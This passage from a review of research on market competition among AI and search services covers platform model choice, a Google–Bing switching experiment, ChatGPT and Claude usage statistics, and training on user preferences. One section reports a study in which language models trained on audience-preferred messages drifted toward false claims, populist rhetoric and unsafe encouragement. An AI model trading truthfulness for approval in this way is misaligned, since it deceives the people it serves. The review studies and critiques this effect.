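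If both learners in a two-learner market can use the same models, the larger learner's market share at equilibrium is at most twice the smaller one's. The smaller learner could always copy the larger one's model and get half of the users for whom that model is right, so at equilibrium it must do at least that well.

### Platforms that choose among ready-made models

Many companies that serve users do not train their own models. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes a market in which developers train models, platforms each pick one from the available pool, and users go to the platform whose model suits them best. Users belong to types, and each model has a quality score for each type. A platform's payoff is its share of users multiplied by the quality they receive. Welfare is the average quality score users get from the best platform available to them.

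One of their examples has two platforms and two equally large types of user. At first, the pool contains only models 1 and 2:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 (added later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Type B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The platforms choose different models. The platform with model 1 wins type A and earns 0.45, and the platform with model 2 wins type B and earns 0.40. Either would earn less if it copied the other. Welfare is 0.85.

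Model 3 is slightly better than model 1 for type A, so the first platform adopts it and earns 0.455. The second platform could keep model 2 and earn 0.40, but if it switches to model 3 too, it gets half of each type and earns 0.42. Both platforms then offer model 3, and neither gains by changing back. Type A gains 0.01 and type B loses 0.03, so welfare falls to 0.84. Welfare would have been 0.855 if the second platform had kept model 2.

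This works for a different reason from the 1/k rule, because the payoff counts quality as well as users. A platform that cared only about its number of users would get half the market with either model 2 or model 3, so it would have no reason to switch. Type B users also stay in the market with a slightly worse model, whereas in the earlier example the users with the rarer need got a wrong answer.

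Wei and colleagues show that such a market may have no pure equilibrium, in which case platforms can keep switching models in a cycle. Adding a platform can also lower welfare, but not if the newcomer's best choice gives no existing platform a reason to change its model, since users then keep all their old options and may gain a new one.

The paper also gives a condition under which all platforms choose the same model because one type of user is common enough. The threshold depends on the models' scores but not on the number of platforms, which can't be right in general. Suppose 70% of users give one model a score of 0.6 and another 0.5, and the other 30% have the opposite scores. This meets the condition. But if ten platforms all offered the majority's model, each would earn 0.057, and a platform that switched to the other model would win the whole minority and earn 0.18. With two or three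 platforms, nobody would gain by switching. As in the simpler markets, a minority is more likely to get a model of its own when the majority is split among many competitors.

### Fair learners in an unfair market

Competition can also change which groups have a good option. In *Fairness under Competition*, Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025) show that a market as a whole can be unfair even when each firm's classifier meets a fairness requirement such as equal opportunity, which gives people who deserve a positive decision the same chance of getting one whatever group they belong to. How unfair the market is depends on how correlated the classifiers are and how much their data overlap.

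Suppose two lenders each approve 80% of the creditworthy applicants in both of two groups. In the first group, the lenders' mistakes are independent, so only 4% of creditworthy applicants get two rejections. In the second, the lenders make the same mistakes, so both reject the same 20%. Each lender treats the groups equally, but a creditworthy person in the second group is five times as likely to end up without a loan.

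## Evidence from web search and AI assistants

All the models so far assume that users choose a service partly for its quality, that the service trains on data from the people who chose it, and that this training improves it for people like them. Economists have measured this feedback loop in web search and found it weak. Users respond little to better results, and a large increase in data improves them only slightly. There is less evidence on AI assistants. ChatGPT and Claude receive different mixes of requests, but the companies' usage reports don't show whether those requests made either model better at anything.

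The search research measures the quality of results by how often people click on the top one. For searches on Bing, this rate measures accuracy for observed users. The research also estimates users' welfare in dollars, which, like experienced quality, depends on the service each person uses. The reports on assistants mostly count what people ask for and contain little information about accuracy.

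### An experiment with Google and Bing users

Google handles about 90% of web searches worldwide. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) investigates why, using a 2024 field experiment with desktop and laptop users in the United States. Participants installed a browser extension that logged the time of each search, the search engine used and the results clicked, but not the query. The final analysis covers the 1,461 people who kept the extension for two months. At the start, 96% of participants did most of their searching on Google.

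The researchers assigned Google users at random to a control group, whose habits did not change, or to one of three other groups:

| Group | What its members did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Chose a default search engine, with instructions for setting it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Switch bonus | Could earn $10 by using Bing for 14 days, then made an active choice | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
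| Default change | Could earn $10 by using Bing for two days, with no reminder to switch back | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among them was still 46% after two months |

A third of the people who had used Bing for two weeks kept it, compared with about one in 80 of those who chose without trying it. The 42% of the $10 group who never switched to Bing probably liked it less to begin with. Even if they all stayed with Google, about 19% of the whole group ended up choosing Bing, which is still far more than one in 80.

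People's opinion of Bing changed over the trial, though Bing did not. In an exit survey, 66% of those who had actively chosen to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Among those in the default-change group who still used Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

In the earlier models, users mostly respond to each service's current quality. The Stanford simulation, in which users learn by trial which recommender suits them, matches these results most closely. But its simulated users never stopped trying the alternatives, whereas most of the real Google users would not have tried Bing unless they were offered money.

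### How strongly quality affects the choice

The experiment also directly tested whether people leave a service when its results get worse. For half of the Google users who were offered $10 to switch for two weeks, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on each Bing page. These users rated Bing's results as less relevant, but the change lowered Bing's market share by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9. The true effect could therefore be zero or as large as about nine points. According to the court in the US government's case against Google, the company's own experiments also suggested that a significant drop in quality would cost it little revenue.

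Users' preferences varied widely. Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31%, which means many were close to indifferent. Offering $25 raised it only to 74%, so a sizeable minority strongly preferred Google.

Allcott and colleagues used these responses to estimate a model of demand, in which two weeks of experience with Bing raises its value to a user of Google's Chrome browser by only 21 cents per fortnight. Because so many people are nearly indifferent, this would raise Bing's share of Chrome users from about 3% to 18% if everyone made an active choice. Reversing the search results lowers Bing's value by an estimated 2 cents per fortnight, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. People respond to what they learn by using a rival, but better-ranked results may do little to attract them.

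The model also includes people who never reconsider their default search engine, an estimated 34% of users (95% confidence interval: 20% to 41%). They resemble the habitual users in Narang and colleagues' model. Each learner receives the same data whether everyone follows habit a third of the time or a representative third of users always do. A habit share of 34% would be below the one half that Narang and colleagues' theorem requires.

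Real search habits are probably stronger than this figure suggests, because even attentive users don't notice Bing improving if they have never tried it. People's favourite search engine is often their browser's default, which is Google on Chrome and Bing on Microsoft's Edge. Habit would make the models overspecialise only if the two groups had different needs, and the experiment can't show whether they do because the extension did not record what people searched for.

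### What extra data does to search results

Microsoft, which owns Bing, gave the researchers access to its search logs. They sampled 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of in the previous year and followed each one for another year. They tested whether the top result became more useful as more people searched for the same term.

Common search terms such as "facebook.com" are easy to answer, so comparing them with rare ones would be misleading. The researchers instead compared each term with itself over time. This comparison can also mislead, because the kind of person who enters a term can change. When a news story breaks, the first people to search for it want to read about it, while later ones may only want to check a date and not need to click. Click rates did tend to fall over time.

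To remove this effect, the researchers used only the changes in click rate that came from changes in the top-ranked result. When Bing replaced the top result, the click rate rose, against the general downward trend. The method assumes that extra data affect clicks only through which results Bing shows and in what order. The fitted relationship is

click rate = 0.1811 + 0.0056 · (n^0.0542 − 1) / 0.0542

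where n is the number of earlier searches for the same term. The curve is almost logarithmic, so each doubling of n adds roughly half a percentage point. The click rate is 18.1% at n = 1, 21.0% at n = 100 and 22.8% at n = 1,000.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. (Putting Bing's 11% share of the US desktop market into the paper's printed formula gives about 25.5%, which is still a small gain from nine times as much data.) The gain is small because Bing already has so much data. A new search engine would gain more, since the fitted click rate rises by 6.1 percentage points as the number of searches for a given term goes from one to 5,000.

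These estimates also provide some of the best evidence that data help the kind of users who supply them. Searches for a term improve the results for later users who search for the same term. The effect could matter for unusual interests, because over 38.7% of Bing searches in a 12-month period were for terms that people entered fewer than 100 times. If Bing's users searched for different things from Google's, which the study did not test, each search engine would become better at its own users' terms.

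The sample contains only new terms, so the estimates for popular terms are extrapolated. The researchers also tried letting Bing learn from searches for other terms, and the results were similar.

### Closing the loop

Allcott and colleagues then combined their estimates of how users choose and how data improve results. They let market shares and search quality adjust to each other until neither changed, and repeated this under several possible policies. The table shows the results for US desktop search:

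| Scenario | Google's market share | Change in users' welfare, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Current market | 88.9% | – |
| Google shares its search and click data | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| All users are attentive, know both search engines' quality and can switch at no cost | 75.7% | +$5.92 |
| The same, with data sharing | 75.6% | +$5.94 |
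| Bing is the default on all browsers | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users must choose | 74.2% | +$0.06 |

When a search engine learns from its new users' data, this generally increases a policy's effect on market shares by only about 1%. For example, if all users were attentive, well informed and free to switch, Google's share would fall to 75.8% with the quality of results held fixed, and to 75.7% once Bing had learned from its new users.

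Data sharing does little because the extra data improve Bing only slightly, users don't respond much to better results, and people who never use Bing don't find out that it has improved. Trying Bing has a much larger effect, so a temporary Bing default followed by a choice shifts market shares without making users worse off on average. A permanent Bing default shifts them more, but leaves many inattentive people with a search engine they like less.

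The researchers call this part of their work speculative, because the data estimates rest on strong assumptions and the estimated response to quality is imprecise. When they assumed the strongest response consistent with their results, data sharing had a larger effect, but still a minor one compared with removing the obstacles to choice. They also assumed that Google would not change its own product in response.

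The model also gives each search engine a single level of quality for all users, which is a more important limit for the question of specialisation. In the model, users can have fixed personal preferences for one engine or the other, but data can't make Bing better for some people and worse for others. The small effect in the table is therefore evidence against a strong tendency towards monopoly, in which more users lead to better results, which attract more users. It doesn't rule out a gradual division of the market by interest.

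### The case against Google

The US government sued Google in 2020, and a federal court ruled in 2024 that the company was a monopolist and had behaved anticompetitively. According to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), the judge let Google keep sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others. In July 2026, antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court to reverse that decision but uphold the finding of monopoly. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states involved want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine on phones.

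Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding itself and argues that it competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). It has also told the trial court that the enforcers are demanding more than the remedies order requires, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides asked for the appeal to be heard as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

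The argument over default payments is therefore about the link that Allcott and colleagues found to matter most. Their model predicts that if a ban made Bing the default everywhere, it would shift a large share of the market and leave users considerably worse off. The experiment covered only desktop computers, though, and switching may be harder on phones.

### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude to do

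In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of them, and more than 70% of all use was unrelated to work. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, compared with 36% for Claude, according to Fortune (2025).

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. OpenAI counted messages by topic. Anthropic counts conversations by the occupation that normally performs the task, and its "computer and mathematical" category covers more than programming. The samples also leave out different things. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, includes only accounts that individuals manage. It excludes business customers and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI says these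 exclusions probably make the data understate technical use.

Newer figures still suggest a difference, though they don't give its exact size:

| | ChatGPT, second quarter of 2026 | Claude.ai, February 2026 | Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the figures count | Messages by topic | Conversations by occupation and purpose | Conversations by main output |
| Main findings | Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking lead; multimedia is 7.8% | Computer and mathematical tasks are 35%; personal use is 42% | Conversational answers and written documents are about a third each; code and technical work is about a sixth |

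The ChatGPT column comes from OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The other two columns come from the March and June editions of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. (Cowork is a product in which Claude carries out longer tasks.) The two editions classify conversations differently, so the lower technical share in June does not by itself show that programmers left. For example, a conversation in which Claude explains how a piece of software works could count as a computer task in March and as an explanation in June.

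Use of Claude.ai became broader between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Anthropic's March report (2026). The share of conversations devoted to the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because new and more casual users arrived. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, which Anthropic attributes partly to student holidays. A strong feedback loop might be expected to have the opposite effect, narrowing each assistant's use as it improved for its existing users.

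Part of the change also came from programmers moving to another Anthropic product. Since August 2025, the share of computer and mathematical tasks has fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in the API, which developers and tools such as Claude Code use to access the model. The ten most common tasks in the API now account for 33% of its traffic, up from 28%. Similarly, OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT.

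Programmers and casual users are thus moving to different products, but some of those products belong to the same company. In the segmented markets of Dean and colleagues' model, by contrast, each group's data go to a different learner. A company with both a chat product and a coding product could use data from one to improve the other, if its terms allow.

### Which conversations can enter training

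Jennifer King's study found that leading US companies feed user inputs back into their models. However, some users' data never enter training. OpenAI (2026) says in its introduction to the Signals project that it leaves out people who have opted out of having their data used for training. Business customers' data also stay out of training by default.

Users who refuse to let a company train on their data, or who use business accounts, may need different things from everyone else. If an assistant attracted many programmers but most of them used accounts whose data the company couldn't train on, their choice would bring the company revenue but add little to the data its models learn from.

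OpenAI's statistics are more useful for research because they omit business accounts and people who opted out, which leaves something close to the pool of ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI can train on. The Decoder notes that they also exclude minors, logged-out users, and deleted or banned accounts. Neither company's usage reports show how many people opt out, how many of the remaining conversations enter training, or how much weight those conversations get compared with other data.

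To show that users' data had made a model better for those users, a company would need to train two otherwise identical versions, one with the data and one without, and compare them on different kinds of task. Researchers can run a rough version of this test with Bing's logs because the results for each search term change separately. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its tasks, so researchers can't tell from usage figures which data produced an improvement.

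### Choosing among one company's models

Data from Claude's paying users give some idea of how closely people match the model to the task. These users can choose between cheaper, faster models and Opus, the most capable class at the time of the March report. They used Opus for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones, compared with 51% overall. For every extra $10 in the hourly wage normally paid for a task, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points in the API.

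People use the stronger model more for demanding work, but the differences are modest and reflect more than quality. Opus costs more per token in the API, subscribers have usage limits, and Claude.ai defaults to Sonnet, a cheaper model. API users have more reason to choose carefully because they often set up automated processes and pay by the token. Choosing between Opus and Sonnet also doesn't deprive Anthropic of data as choosing a rival's model would.

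The March report also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was about three points among people doing the same kinds of task, and about four points after further adjustments for the model, the type of use and the user's country.

Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better with practice. It also points out that people who had poor results may have left, so the long-standing users are those Claude happens to suit. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled this kind of selection by quality. A third possibility is that training has adapted Claude to its long-standing users. All three would produce the same gap, but only the third would be evidence that these users' data changed the model.

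Users may also bring harder work as models improve. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%, with increases in almost every kind of work. If users are bringing harder work, the data a company collects can change even when nobody switches to a rival.

### Training on the messages that win

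The theoretical models usually treat the service a user prefers as the better one for that user, but people may prefer a persuasive message because it misleads them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a language model trains on the messages an audience prefers.

They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three settings. The models wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each setting had 1,024 real descriptions or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 characters.

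Training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote two competing messages from the same source text, with some reasoning before each.
2. Each audience member commented on both messages and chose one.
3. The model trained on the message that most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other.

In a second version, which El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They then had the trained models compete against the original ones and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content. Human evaluators tested the accuracy of these checks.

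The table shows the results with text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had not changed the model's appeal.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original model | Messages with false claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
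| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

Both models also used populist rhetoric more often in the campaign messages and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in the social media posts. Of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, only false claims in Llama's social media posts became rarer. El and Zou report that the models produced harmful content even when told to be truthful.

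Some of the paper's headline figures make its results sound more dramatic than they are. The paper reports that a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% is the number of percentage points by which Qwen's win rate exceeded 50%, while the 188.6% is a relative increase from a low starting level, equal to a rise of 3.1 percentage points. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% sales gain raised deception by 5.7%, and the method that raised deception by 14% increased sales by 5.9%.

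False claims could increase with almost no gain in wins. When Qwen trained only on winning sales pitches, its win rate barely changed, at 50.1%, but the share of pitches with false claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, or from nine to about 15 in 1,024. Llama's social media posts, however, became both more popular and more accurate. Audience choice pushed the models towards false claims in most cases, but evidently not through a single mechanism that links appeal to deception.

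El and Zou also checked one result with people. Participants compared sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback, and they preferred the later version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Training on simulated choices therefore also made the pitches more attractive to real people. The test did not measure whether buyers would be happy with the product afterwards.

This experiment supports the claim that training on users' choices moves a model towards what those users prefer. It doesn't show that competition divides users among specialised models, because both messages in each training pair came from the same model and no rival companies collected data from different users. The win rate also measures none of the three kinds of success used to compare the theoretical models. If people choose a pitch because it is misleading, a service can gain users while the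 quality users experience falls.

### Other reasons why models differ

The feedback loop could explain why a model is both good at programming and popular with programmers, but the company could equally have decided to build a good programming model, which programmers then chose. OpenAI's data include a case where the product change came first. After the company released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages involving multimedia rose to 7.8%. Data collected only after the release would show strong image tools and many people using them, but the demand for images would not explain how the tools became good.

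Companies can also get training data without attracting the users who would supply it. They can buy data, as in Kwon and colleagues' simulations, train on rivals' outputs, or generate data themselves. El and Zou trained models entirely on the choices of simulated people, and the Llama model's sales pitches still appealed more to real people. For programming, a company can run a model's code and check whether it works, without involving users. The more a company relies on such methods, the less its models depend on who its customers are.

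Price affects the mix of users too. Anthropic suggests that students may choose Opus less often because they are more careful about usage limits. Differences in price between companies could likewise sort users by how much they are willing to pay, even if the models started out equally good at every task. The resulting differences in data could make the models diverge.

Finally, people may use several services. In the search experiment, only 6.6% of participants made more than a tenth of their searches on a search engine other than their default. The OpenAI and Anthropic reports each cover one company's products, so they can't show how many people use both ChatGPT and Claude or how those people divide their work. If someone uses one assistant for code and another for recipes, each company receives a biased sample of that person's requests, as in Dean and colleagues' example of two language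 models. The bias is much smaller if the person sends the same question to both assistants and compares the answers, because both companies then receive the request.
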